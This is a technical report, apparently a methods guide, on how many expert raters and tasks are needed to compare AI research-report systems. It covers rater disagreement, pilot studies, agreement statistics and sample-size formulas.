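The experts then audited the claims in three more rounds. In each audit, they saw the verdict and evidence of an AI fact-checker, a stronger one each time, and decided whether its case was better than the existing one. After all four rounds, they were right on 90.9% of the test claims.

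A second look alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. In the first audit, experts corrected their own mistakes on 22.4% of the test claims, and the AI checker was right on all of those claims. On another 11.2%, the expert and the checker were both wrong, and the expert never found the error. On 2.8%, the checker misled experts who had been right.

In the study by Huang and colleagues, checking 944 claims from 20 reports took over 400 hours, or about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and at that rate checking 300 would take 125 hours. The researchers therefore sampled claims, favouring those that were important to the report's argument or that an automatic checker had marked as doubtful. That is a sensible way to find errors, but such a sample will usually contain a higher share of false claims than the whole report. To compare two systems'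 error rates, an evaluator should draw claims at random or correct for how they were chosen.

### Errors that all raters share

Having three experts judge each claim would improve accuracy only a little. If each expert is right on 60.8% of claims and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority vote of three experts would be right on 66%, and that of 101 experts on about 99%.

Now suppose that every expert misjudges the same 30% of claims, perhaps because those claims cite a real paper for something it doesn't quite show, and that each expert is right on 87% of the rest. Each expert still scores about 61%. A majority of three scores 67%, but no panel can score more than 70%, because adding experts doesn't correct the mistakes they all make.

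Agreement between the experts would be a misleading sign of accuracy. Two experts would agree on 52% of claims in the first case and 84% in the second, although individual experts are equally accurate in both. Huang and colleagues saw a similar problem in their pilot, where second annotators from a slightly different field often deferred to the first. Such deference can raise agreement without making the answers more correct.

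Missed errors also distort comparisons between systems. Suppose 20% of system A's claims and 10% of system B's are false, and experts catch 60% of false claims but also reject 10% of true ones. They will reject 20% of A's claims and 15% of B's. The measured difference is half the true one, so detecting it takes roughly four times as many claims. If A's errors are more convincing and experts catch only 30% of them, they will reject 14% of A's claims, and A will look slightly more accurate than B, however many experts take part.

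An evaluator can help experts judge more accurately by giving them more time, better sources or an automatic checker's evidence. The evaluator can also plant a few claims with known answers to find out how many errors the experts miss. The planted errors should resemble those the systems make, or the measured accuracy won't apply to the reports.

### How close the expert is to the question

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether experts' knowledge of the exact topic matters. Four of the five experts first judged reports on five benchmark questions each, in or near their own fields. All five then wrote five questions each on topics they knew intimately and judged the answers. The benchmark's overall scores matched 65% of the experts' preferences in the first round, when they were "near-experts", but only 57% in the second, when they were "deep experts".

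In a follow-up, the experts reviewed 151 passages where they and the automatic judge had disagreed about relevance. Near-experts more often changed their minds and accepted the judge's view, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. The researchers conclude that the automatic judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The two percentages come from 60 and 75 pairs, and the gap of about 8 points is no larger than its standard error. The follow-up reports a significant difference, with a test statistic of 2.94, but it treats the 151 passages as independent when they came from 20 reports. If the correlation within reports were 0.2, to take an illustrative value, the passages would carry as much information as about 65 independent ones, and the statistic would fall to about 1.9, just below the usual threshold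 for significance. The questions also differed between the two conditions, and another system replaced Elicit in the second, so expertise wasn't the only thing that changed.

Huang and colleagues noticed a similar effect in their pilot but give no figures. Specialists in training language models by reinforcement learning were often slower and less accurate when checking a report on language models that retrieve documents, and vice versa. A job title or PhD in "AI" may therefore be too broad a requirement for checking technical claims.

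The right choice of raters depends on whose judgement the evaluation is meant to represent. Hwang and colleagues recommend deep experts when the evaluation requires judging technical detail, and suggest that near-experts may be more suitable when it is meant to reflect general users. A company whose generalist analysts will read the reports may learn more from ratings by other generalists, with specialists checking some of the claims.

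Having experts judge answers to their own questions makes the study harder to analyse. A second rater will usually know less about a question than the expert who wrote it. But if each expert is the only rater for their own questions, and one expert prefers A on all five, the evaluator can't tell whether A is good at such questions or the expert simply likes A's style. Recruiting pairs of experts from the same narrow field, and having each also judge answers to the other's questions, would help separate these two explanations.

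### Adding up the hours

A study by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI gives an idea of how many hours a thorough preference study takes. Their test uses 220 tasks from 44 occupations, and the outputs include slides and spreadsheets as well as written reports. Each model did every task three times, and three professionals compared each output with a human expert's work, which makes nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so each model would need roughly 2,000 hours if graders did every comparison separately. The total may well have been lower, because graders could rank several outputs at once.

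The first time a professional graded a task, it took an average of 109 minutes, worth $86 at median wages, though the researchers think those wages are too low for people this experienced. If all 1,980 comparisons for one model took that long, they would require about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. Later comparisons on the same task should go faster because the grader already knows the request and its files, which is a good reason to keep the same people on a task. But the nine comparisons on each task are correlated, much like rubric items on one report, so 1,980 comparisons on 220 tasks provide less information than 1,980 on separate tasks.

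Writing the tasks also takes time. Wang and colleagues spent over 1,500 hours on 100 tasks, or more than 15 hours each. They surveyed users about their needs and had specialists draft questions. Two AI research tools then suggested what was unclear, and the specialists settled each question's scope. GPT-5 drafted the checklists, and three more groups of people reviewed the questions and checklists and resolved conflicts. A study that asks only for overall preferences could skip the checklists, but the researchers don't say how many hours the checklists took.

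Writing the 194 tasks needed to detect a 60% win rate would take 2,910 hours at 15 hours per task. Judging each pair of reports once would take 194 hours at an hour per pair. Even at three hours per task, writing would take three times as long as judging. Rushing the writing is risky, because if a task doesn't specify its audience or scope, two systems may answer different questions and raters will have to guess which one the user meant.

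However, a good task can be reused. Some of Wang and colleagues' questions contain a placeholder for the current date, so researchers can use them in later studies to ask for up-to-date answers. They still have to pay for judging each time, because new systems write new reports.

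## Running a pilot to measure how much experts disagree

The number of raters and tasks a study needs depends on how much its experts disagree, and about what. A small pilot can roughly measure that disagreement, though it can't reliably show which system is better. It also reveals practical problems, such as reports that take twice as long to read as planned, while they are still easy to fix.

### Setting up the pilot

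In a useful pilot, several experts read the same reports, which come from at least two systems given the same tasks. If every expert read different reports, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a low score came from a harsh expert or a weak report. If all the reports came from one system, the pilot would show how lenient each expert is but not whether the experts disagree about which system is better. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), which presents a platform where people compare research agents, created this kind of overlap by giving annotators the same four queries. Four queries can reveal that annotators misunderstand the instructions, but they are too few to show how much the result varies from task to task.

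The systems in the pilot should be about as close in quality as those in the main study. In Hwang and colleagues' study, two experts gave the same verdict 55.3% of the time when comparing the two best systems and 73.1% of the time when comparing the best with the worst. A pilot that pairs a leading product with an obviously weak one will therefore overstate how much experts will agree in the main study.

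The pilot's raters should come from the same pool as the main study's, because three colleagues who trained together probably share tastes. They need the same instructions and time limits as the main study's raters, and they should finish their ratings before discussing them. Having a few of them rate some reports again several weeks later also helps, because an expert who reverses many of their own verdicts won't agree closely with anyone else. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* distinguishes agreement between reviewers from one reviewer's consistency over time, and only repeat ratings can measure the second.

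Pilot ratings can usually count towards the main study if the instructions and systems stay the same. To reuse them, the evaluator must set the sample size from the amount of disagreement alone, without considering which system is ahead.

### Separating the sources of disagreement

The invented energy study from the start of this report can serve as a pilot. The table shows A's lead over B in each rater's scores:

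| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Task 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Task 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1.0 |
| Task 4 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Rater average | 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Each of these leads is a difference between scores from the same rater, so the rater's leniency has already cancelled out. In the original scores, the three raters' averages over both systems were 5.75, 7.5 and 5.0. The variance of these averages, 1.65, matters only when systems are judged against an absolute standard.

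The next step is to find the remainder, the part of each lead that neither the task nor the rater explains. The expected lead is the task average plus the rater average minus the overall average. For Rater 3 on Task 1, that is 1.0 + (−1.0) − 0.5 = −0.5. The actual lead is 0, so the remainder is 0.5. Rater 1's four remainders are all zero, and the other eight are all plus or minus 0.5, so the squared remainders add up to 2. Dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives a variance of 0.33. The divisor is 6 instead of 12 because the task and rater averages were calculated from the same twelve leads.

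The task averages have a variance of 1, but some of that is leftover noise. Each task average combines three raters, so it contains a third of the remainder variance, or 0.11. System-by-task variation is what is left:

$$1 - \frac{0.33}{3} = 0.89$$

The rater averages have a variance of 1.75, and each combines four tasks, so system-by-rater variation is

$$1.75 - \frac{0.33}{4} = 1.67$$

| Source of variation in A's lead | Variance | Standard deviation |
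|---|---|---|
| System-by-rater | 1.67 | 1.3 points |
| System-by-task | 0.89 | 0.9 points |
| Remainder | 0.33 | 0.6 points |

System-by-rater variance is the largest of the three variances in this pilot, and adding tasks would not reduce it. The formula for the size of the main study uses all three.

With real data, the subtraction sometimes gives a negative number. A variance can't be negative, so analysts usually replace the estimate with zero. A zero estimate of this kind shows only that the pilot was too small to detect the variation, not that the variation is absent.

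### How far to trust three or four raters

The estimate of 1.67 comes from only three raters, so it could be wrong by a large factor. If raters' preferences follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the variance of their average leads runs from 0.27 to 39.5 times the estimate with three raters, and from 0.32 to 13.9 times with four. Adding a fourth or fifth task per rater barely narrows the interval, because its width depends on the number of raters.

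A sensible precaution is to plan with a pessimistic value of the variance, such as the upper limit that the true variance would exceed in only one pilot in five. With three raters, that limit is 4.5 times the pilot's estimate. The table shows the multipliers for four pilots that each take 48 hours, assuming an expert needs an hour to judge a pair of reports.

| Pilot | Multiplier for variance of rater averages | Multiplier for variance of task averages |
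|---|---|---|
| 3 raters, 16 tasks | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 raters, 12 tasks | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 raters, 8 tasks | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 12 raters, 4 tasks | 1.6 | 3.0 |

Six raters and eight tasks is a reasonable compromise. An evaluator who is mainly worried that experts will disagree about the systems could move closer to twelve raters.

In the invented pilot, the pessimistic variance of the rater averages is 1.75 × 4.5 = 7.9. Subtracting the noise leaves 7.8, which gives a standard deviation of 2.8 points instead of 1.3. So much disagreement over which system is better would be surprising on a scale from 1 to 10, and the value is this high mostly because the pilot had only three raters. The evaluator can calculate the main study's size with each standard deviation. If the two sizes require very different budgets, a few more pilot raters are probably worth their cost.

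### Percentage agreement and chance

Most published studies report *percentage agreement*, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict, rather than variance components. In the invented pilot, Rater 1 prefers A on three tasks and calls a tie on Task 3. Rater 2 prefers A on three tasks and B on Task 3. Rater 3 calls a tie on Task 1 and prefers B on the other three. Comparing each of the three pairs of raters on all four tasks gives twelve comparisons. The verdicts match in four of them, so agreement is 33%, or 50% if a tie against a preference earns half credit.

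Some matches happen by luck. *Chance-corrected* measures, such as Cohen's kappa, compare the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that raters would reach if they gave their verdicts at random but kept the same overall shares of A, B and ties:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the pilot, half of all verdicts favour A, a third favour B and a sixth are ties, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 0.25 + 0.11 + 0.03 = 0.39$. Strict agreement of 33% then gives a kappa of −0.09, slightly worse than chance.

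Kappa's correction for chance agreement depends heavily on how one-sided the verdicts are. If each system wins half the time, two raters choosing at random would agree on 50% of cases, so 84% agreement gives a kappa of 0.68. If one system wins 90% of the time, raters choosing at random at that rate would agree on 82% of cases, so the same 84% gives a kappa of only 0.11. Kappa is low in the second case because the raters' verdicts hardly distinguish one task from another, but those raters may still be useful, since they agree that one system is far better.

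### Published figures

Published agreement on long AI-written answers and similar work ranges from 55% (Hwang and colleagues) to 84% (*ResearchQA*; Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The experts in *ResearchQA* compared answers to scholarly questions. *OpenScholar* (2024), which tested a system for reviewing scientific literature, and *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of research tasks with an automatic scoring method, both report about 68%. Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% for professional work.

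| Study | Agreement | What the experts compared | Treatment of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 55.0% | Reports by six systems | A tie against a preference is a disagreement |
| *OpenScholar* | 68% | AI answers with answers by human experts | Ties kept; 70% under a looser rule |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | 68.4% | Reports by four systems | Preferences come from scores |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 71% | AI work with a professional's | A tie against a preference gets half credit |
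| Yifei and colleagues | 84% | Answers by two systems | Preferences reduced to two categories |

The difference in agreement between ResearchQA and Hwang and colleagues doesn't show that ResearchQA had better raters, because the treatment of ties alone can change the figure substantially. Hwang and colleagues write that giving half credit when only one expert calls a tie raises their agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. Half credit can't raise it that much, because even if all the remaining 45% of cases involved a tie, it would add only 22.5 points. The increase fits full credit, with one expert calling a tie and the other stating a preference in 27.9% of cases. Half credit would then give about 69%, close to the 71% that Patwardhan and colleagues obtained with half credit.

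The rule for ties also changes how much agreement to expect by chance. If a fifth of verdicts are ties and the rest split evenly, raters guessing at random would average 36% agreement under the strict rule and 52% with half credit.

Another difference is what each rater's verdict is compared with. Yifei and colleagues used the most common verdict on each pair of answers as its final label. Comparing raters with such a label can overstate their agreement if their own votes helped decide it. For example, three people choosing between A and B by coin toss would each match the majority 75% of the time.

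The studies also differ in the material the experts rated. OpenScholar's experts spent about five minutes on each comparison of an AI answer with a human one. Some had only one expert, so those comparisons did not count toward the agreement figure. In DeepResearch Bench, an expert spent about an hour and a half on the four reports for one task. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

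### Why agreement doesn't give a sample size

Even an agreement rate from an identical study would not show how many raters and tasks to use. In each of the three invented situations below, two experts agree on 68% of verdicts, with no ties.

| Behind the 68% | A's win rate | What a study needs |
|---|---|---|
| Every expert prefers A on 80% of tasks, with random lapses | 80% | About 20 tasks |
| On half the tasks 80% of experts prefer A, and on the other half 80% prefer B | 50% | No number of tasks will find a winner |
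| 80% of experts always prefer A and 20% always prefer B | 80% | About 20 different experts |

In each case, the chance that two experts agree is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In the third situation, a panel of three has a 10% chance of including at least two people who always prefer B, and that panel would favour B even after reading a thousand tasks. The agreement rate combines the size of the difference between systems with several kinds of disagreement, but a sample size calculation needs a separate estimate of each.

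### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, researchers often report the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between reports}}{\text{variance between reports} + \text{variance from rating error}}$$

The ICC has the same limitation as percentage agreement. Suppose reports differ with a variance of 0.3 and rating error has a variance of 0.7, which gives an ICC of 0.3. Adding some terrible reports might raise the first variance to 2.8. The ICC would then be 0.8, even though the raters would be no better at comparing two good reports.

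Versions of the ICC differ in whether they count differences in rater leniency as error, and in whether they describe a single rating or the average of several. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers rate 200 conversations about films. From the same ratings of recommendation accuracy, one model gave an ICC of 0.00 and another gave a single-rating reliability of 0.30. They attribute the gap to leniency, which only the second model estimates separately. But both formulas count leniency as error, so the gap could also come from a problem in fitting the first model.

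Small samples give very imprecise estimates of the ICC. With 200 conversations and five raters each, Müller and colleagues expected a 95% interval of about plus or minus 0.06 around an ICC of 0.6. With 20 reports and three raters, a pilot would have an interval of about plus or minus 0.29 around an ICC of 0.3, so it could hardly distinguish modest reliability from none.

DeepResearch Bench calculated an ICC for each of 50 tasks, using three experts' scores for four reports. It treated a negative ICC as a sign of poor reliability and excluded the 13 tasks with negative values from some of its analyses. But if the true ICC were 0.3 on every task, about 27% of samples this small would give a negative value by chance, close to the 26% observed. The excluded tasks may therefore have been no harder to judge than the others. Removing them raises the experts' apparent agreement with the automatic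 judge, so evaluators should avoid excluding pilot tasks because of a negative ICC.

### A study with less agreement than chance

*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, June 2026), a lung-cancer study, had a negative ICC for its main measure. The researchers asked six AI models to plan an analysis of public genetic data that would predict which patients respond to immunotherapy. Nine outputs came from models working alone, and twelve came from an agent that could also use a package of instructions and tools for medical research. Two experts scored all 21 outputs from 1 to 7 without knowing which ones came from the agent.

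Outputs produced with the package averaged 5.50 for overall quality and the others averaged 5.11, a difference of 0.39 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.90). The two experts' scores for the same output differed by 0.67 on average. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was −0.15 for a single expert's rating and −0.36 for the average of the two experts' ratings.

With two raters, this kind of ICC is negative only when outputs that one expert rated higher tended to get lower scores from the other, which a difference in leniency can't cause. However, 21 outputs are too few to show that the experts had opposite standards, since a rough 95% interval around −0.15 runs from about −0.5 to 0.3. Most outputs also received similar scores, so there was little real difference between them for the experts to agree on.

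Yao and colleagues stress that the experts' disagreement of 0.67 exceeds the difference of 0.39 between the two conditions. This is less of a problem than it looks, because 0.67 describes single outputs, while 0.39 is the difference between averages of 9 and 12 outputs, in which much of the noise cancels. Having only one task and two experts is a more serious obstacle to any general claim. The study can't show whether the package helps on other research questions or would impress other specialists, and the researchers rightly call the result exploratory.

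### What averaging several raters achieves

If one expert's score is unreliable, the average of several will be better. The *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the improvement. Set the total variance of a single rating to 1, and let $r$ be its reliability. Real differences between reports then have a variance of $r$, and rating error has a variance of $1 - r$. Averaging $k$ raters with independent errors leaves the first unchanged and divides the second by $k$. The reliability of the average is therefore

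$$r_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With a single-rater reliability of 0.3, three raters give 0.9/1.6 = 0.56. Solving for $k$ shows how many raters a target $R$ requires:

$$k = \frac{R(1-r)}{r(1-R)}$$

For a target of 0.8, this is 0.56/0.06 = 9.3, so ten raters.

| Reliability of one rater | Reliability of three raters | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 36 |
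| 0.3 | 0.56 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 4 |

Müller and colleagues did an equivalent calculation for their film conversations, which had about five raters each. The reliability of accuracy ratings rose from 0.30 to 0.69. For ratings of how human the recommender seemed, reliability rose from 0.12 to only 0.41.

These numbers apply to the scores of individual reports. They matter for deciding which of 50 reports are good enough to publish, or for getting trustworthy scores to test an automatic judge. A comparison of two systems averages over many reports, so it can be precise even when each score is unreliable. An evaluator who follows the table and hires ten raters per report to compare two systems may waste most of the money. The formula also counts errors that all raters share as real differences between reports.

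### Evidence from grant review

Few studies have measured disagreement on long AI-written reports in detail, but research funders have decades of data on experts judging dense documents. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations (ICCs) for average ratings of 0.18 to 0.37 in nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 in six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund.

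*Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) is the source of the Austrian data, which cover 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals, or 2.8 per proposal. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse gives a reliability of about 0.18 to 0.30 for one reviewer. That makes 0.3 a reasonable, perhaps optimistic, starting guess for one expert's score of one report. However, grant reviewers also have to predict whether a project will succeed, which readers of a finished report don't have to do.

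The range of quality among the reports also affects the ICC. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes seven earlier studies with ICCs from 0.00 to 0.50 for several raters together. Some of these studies included only the strongest applications, such as the top 18%, and an analysis of the full range found higher values. If the leading AI systems all write fairly good reports, an evaluator should expect ICCs closer to those from the studies of only strong applications.

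In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Their scores for the best applications were closer together, but they agreed less often because the cut-off for funding fell between "excellent" and "good", where small differences change the verdict. Experts asked whether reports are "ready to publish" could disagree for the same reason.

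Experts don't always disagree much, which is one more reason to measure disagreement in a pilot instead of borrowing a figure from another study. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among reviewers of proposals to a large European research programme, where each proposal usually had three reviewers.

### Error or a real difference in values

Some disagreement comes from mistakes, such as overlooking a false claim or reading the scale backwards. But experts can also read a report correctly and still value different things. *Registered report protocol*, a plan for a study of grant reviewers, notes that some disagreement is desirable because reviewers bring different expertise. Hwang and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement among their experts reflects different ideas of a good answer. This is plausible, but each expert contributed at most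 30 pairs from ten questions to that analysis, so some of the apparent differences could be due to chance.

A pilot can help to tell the two apart, first by showing whether the disagreement lasts. In the invented pilot, Rater 3's average lead for A is at least two points below the other raters' leads on Tasks 1 and 2, and again on Tasks 3 and 4. Random lapses would rarely be so consistent. But Rater 3 may be repeating the same mistake, so the evaluator should ask Rater 3 to point to the passages behind the scores. If Rater 3 believes that A made up a statistic, someone can check the source, but if Rater 3 cares more about sourcing than breadth, there is nothing to correct.

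How the evaluator should handle a real difference between raters depends on the claim. If the claim covers experts in general, the evaluator should keep such raters and recruit more people, because the result should reflect the share of experts who think like Rater 3. If a buyer has already decided that sourcing matters most, the evaluator can state that in the instructions. The result will then show which system better meets that buyer's priorities, not which one experts prefer.

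### What training can change

Training works best when raters disagree because of misunderstandings. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) had 75 professors of public health score short descriptions of research proposals. Those who first watched a training video used the scale more accurately, agreed more closely with each other and spent longer reading the criteria than those who didn't. Both experienced reviewers and novices benefited.

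Training raters may improve a comparison of systems less than expected. If it mainly makes harsh and generous raters use the scale alike, it reduces differences in leniency, which already cancel out when the same people rate both systems. To see whether training improved the comparison, the evaluator should check whether system-by-rater variation or the remaining unexplained variation fell.

Choosing raters more carefully may not reduce disagreement much either. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It examined factors including the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, and most of the effects on disagreement were small.

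Discussion between raters is riskier than training. The Marie Curie study cites earlier research in which panel discussions reduced disagreement among reviewers without making the final score more reliable. If three raters talk until they agree, they may settle on the view of the most confident one, and another panel could settle on a different view. The three matching scores would then carry little more information than one. Raters can still discuss a few practice reports to find unclear instructions, as long as they score the study's reports independently. If the instructions change substantially as a result, the pilot no longer measures the disagreement to expect in the main study, and at least part of it needs repeating with new reports.

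## Calculating the number of tasks and raters

From a pilot, the evaluator can estimate how much A's lead over B varies from task to task, how much it varies from rater to rater, and how much variation is left over. These three variances let the evaluator calculate the error of a planned study before paying for it. With only three raters, the error is often too large no matter how many tasks the study includes.

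### The error of a difference

Suppose $R$ raters each score both systems' reports on the same $T$ tasks. The score that rater $r$ gives A's report on task $t$ is a sum of several parts:

$$X_{Atr} = q_A + d_t + l_r + m_{tr} + u_{At} + v_{Ar} + e_{Atr}$$

Here $q_A$ is A's true average quality, $d_t$ reflects the task's difficulty, and $l_r$ is the rater's leniency. The part $m_{tr}$ covers cases such as a rater who marks every report on their own specialty harshly. None of these last three depends on the system, so B's score contains exactly the same amounts. Subtracting B's score from A's removes them:

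$$X_{Atr} - X_{Btr} = (q_A - q_B) + (u_{At} - u_{Bt}) + (v_{Ar} - v_{Br}) + (e_{Atr} - e_{Btr})$$

The first bracket is A's true lead, and the other three are errors. The evaluator averages the $u$ terms over $T$ tasks, the $v$ terms over $R$ raters and the $e$ terms over all $TR$ combinations. Each bracket holds two independent errors, so its variance is twice that of one error. The variance of A's average lead is therefore

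$$\text{Var} = 2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{st}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sr}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{TR}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2_{st}$ is the system-by-task variance, $\sigma^2_{sr}$ is the system-by-rater variance and $\sigma^2_e$ is the residual variance, listed as the remainder in the pilot's table. Only adding tasks reduces the system-by-task term. This term includes the random variation from a single run, because all the raters read the same report. Only adding raters reduces the system-by-rater term, while every extra rating reduces the residual term.

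*Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (Jiang, Wand and Ghosh, 2025) proves a related result for large studies, including those where some rater-task combinations have more ratings than others. If a rating depends on both the rater and the task, the error of the estimate is the variance between raters divided by the number of raters, plus the variance between tasks divided by the number of tasks. The proof assumes many ratings of every combination, so the residual term drops out, but that term can't be ignored in a study with one rating per combination.

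The factor of two is easy to apply twice by mistake. The variances from the invented pilot (0.89 for tasks, 1.67 for raters and 0.33 for the remainder) describe A's *lead*, so they already include it. For that study of four tasks and three raters, the variance is

$$\frac{0.89}{4} + \frac{1.67}{3} + \frac{0.33}{12} = 0.81$$

and the standard error is 0.90. This is the error for a conclusion about new tasks and new raters together. It is larger than the 0.5 for new tasks alone or the 0.76 for new raters alone. With the multiplier for three raters, 4.30, the 95% interval around A's half-point lead runs from −3.4 to 4.4.

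### A worked example

A more realistic study, scored on a scale from 1 to 10, might have a system-by-task variance of 1.0, a system-by-rater variance of 0.15 and a residual variance of 2.0. Doubling 0.15 and taking the square root gives 0.55, so disagreement between raters would be fairly mild, with about two thirds of them having a lasting preference within 0.55 points of the average lead.

With 30 tasks and 3 raters, the variance is 2 × (1.0/30 + 0.15/3 + 2.0/90) = 0.211, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.46. The minimum detectable difference at 80% power is 2.8 times the standard error. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.842, as in the calculation for win rates.

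| Design | Variance from tasks | Variance from raters | Residual | Standard error | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, 3 raters | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.044 | 0.46 | 1.29 |
| 100 tasks, 3 raters | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.013 | 0.37 | 1.02 |
| 30 tasks, 10 raters | 0.067 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Unlimited tasks, 3 raters | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

The second and third designs both need 300 comparisons, but the one with ten raters is more precise. It is almost as precise as three raters would be with unlimited tasks. System-by-rater variance is by far the smallest of the three components in this example, yet with three raters it contributes almost half of the error at 30 tasks and three quarters at 100.

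### The limit set by the smaller sample

Psychologists have the same problem when a group of people all respond to the same set of faces or words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that if the number of participants or the number of items stays fixed, increasing the other generally raises power only to a limit below 100%. They note that many researchers expect enough participants to guarantee adequate power. Studies in one field they cite averaged 80 participants but only 12 targets (the faces or other things participants responded to).

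Evaluators of long reports usually have dozens of tasks but only a handful of experts. A shortage of either tasks or raters limits precision, however many there are of the other. With 30 tasks and unlimited raters, the standard error in the example would still be 0.26, so the minimum detectable difference at 80% power would be about 0.7 points.

Judd and colleagues suggest enlarging the smaller sample when the two samples have similar variances. Adding 10 to a sample of 10 will usually increase power more than adding 10 to a sample of 300. When one sample varies much more than the other, it is better to enlarge the more variable one.

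### The extra penalty for few raters

The table above is too optimistic for three raters because it uses a multiplier of 1.96, which assumes that the evaluator knows the standard error. The evaluator actually has to estimate it from the same ratings. If most of the error comes from raters, that estimate is based on only three numbers, one per rater.

Suppose three raters each judge enough tasks to measure their average leads for A almost exactly, and the leads are 1.6, 0.8 and 0.3 points. The mean lead is 0.9 points, with a standard error of 0.38. The mean is 2.4 standard errors from zero, which would be significant by the usual rule of about two. But with only three raters, the estimated standard error can easily be too small, because they may happen to agree more closely than experts in general do. The 95% interval should therefore extend 4.30 standard errors on either side of the mean,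 from −0.7 to 2.5 points, which includes zero.

These multipliers come from the *t distribution*, which allows for error in the estimated standard error. Using 1.96 instead makes false positives more common. When rater variation dominates and the systems are equally good, the test would be significant 19% of the time with three raters and about 8% of the time with ten, instead of 5%.

The effect on power is even larger. With three raters, the true difference must be 5.65 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected, about twice the usual 2.8. The table applies these corrections to the example, assuming unlimited tasks.

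| Raters | 95% multiplier | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power | Power if A's true lead is 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 6.3 points | 16% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 1.8 points | 42% |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.2 points | 68% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.9 points | 86% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.5 points | Over 99% |

Results from two raters are nearly useless for drawing conclusions about experts in general. Increasing the number of raters from three to five halves the smallest detectable difference and costs relatively little.

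With a limited number of tasks, part of the error comes from task variation. The evaluator can estimate task variation better than rater variation because there are more tasks than raters, so the right multiplier lies between 1.96 and the value in the table. Judd and colleagues use a standard approximation to find it. For the 30 tasks and 3 raters in the example, the approximation gives a multiplier of about 2.75 and a minimum detectable difference of about 1.7 points.

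However, the same approximation gives about 1.6 points for 100 tasks and 1.8 for unlimited tasks. More tasks can't make a study less informative, so the figures for 30 and 100 tasks are probably too low. A cautious planner can use the multiplier for the smaller of the two samples in every case. This gives 2.6 points for 30 tasks and 3 raters, 2.1 for 100 tasks and 3 raters, and 1.0 for 30 tasks and 10 raters.

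Judd and colleagues also offer a free web calculator. Their model defines a rater's or task's effect as half the difference between conditions, so the correct inputs are half the system-by-rater and system-by-task variances given here. The residual variance stays the same.

### Solving for the number of tasks

An evaluator usually knows the smallest difference that matters, $D$, and wants the number of tasks. If $M$ is the number of standard errors needed for 80% power, the standard error must be $D/M$. Putting this into the variance formula and solving for $T$ gives

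$$T = \frac{\sigma^2_{st} + \sigma^2_e/R}{\dfrac{D^2}{2M^2} - \dfrac{\sigma^2_{sr}}{R}}$$

If the denominator is zero or negative, no number of tasks is enough, and the study needs more raters. For a difference of 1 point in the example, the formula gives these counts:

| Raters | Tasks with $M$ = 2.8 | Tasks with the cautious $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 121 | No number is enough |
| 5 | 42 | About 260 |
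| 6 | 35 | About 87 |
| 8 | 28 | 45 |
| 10 | 25 | 34 |
| 20 | 20 | 23 |

The cautious column somewhat overstates the number of tasks needed for larger panels, where raters contribute less of the error. The two columns differ widely for five or six raters, which is a reason to recruit a few more if possible. With eight or more, the choice of multiplier matters much less.

All of these numbers depend on the system-by-rater variance, which is the hardest to estimate. In the invented pilot, the rater variance of A's lead was 1.67, compared with 0.3 in this example. With a variance of 1.67, detecting a 1-point lead would take at least 16 raters, even with unlimited tasks. With the pessimistic value of 7.8 from the same pilot, it would take about 64. Researchers can learn from a three-rater pilot that expert disagreement is a serious problem, but they can't learn how many experts would solve it.

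### An early warning from shorter texts

Evaluations of shorter texts have had this problem for years. Card and colleagues examined human ratings in papers from a major language-processing conference in 2019. Of the experiments, 57% had three ratings per item and 69% had 100 items or fewer. Their simulations found that a typical study with three raters and 100 items could detect only differences of about a fifth of the scale or larger.

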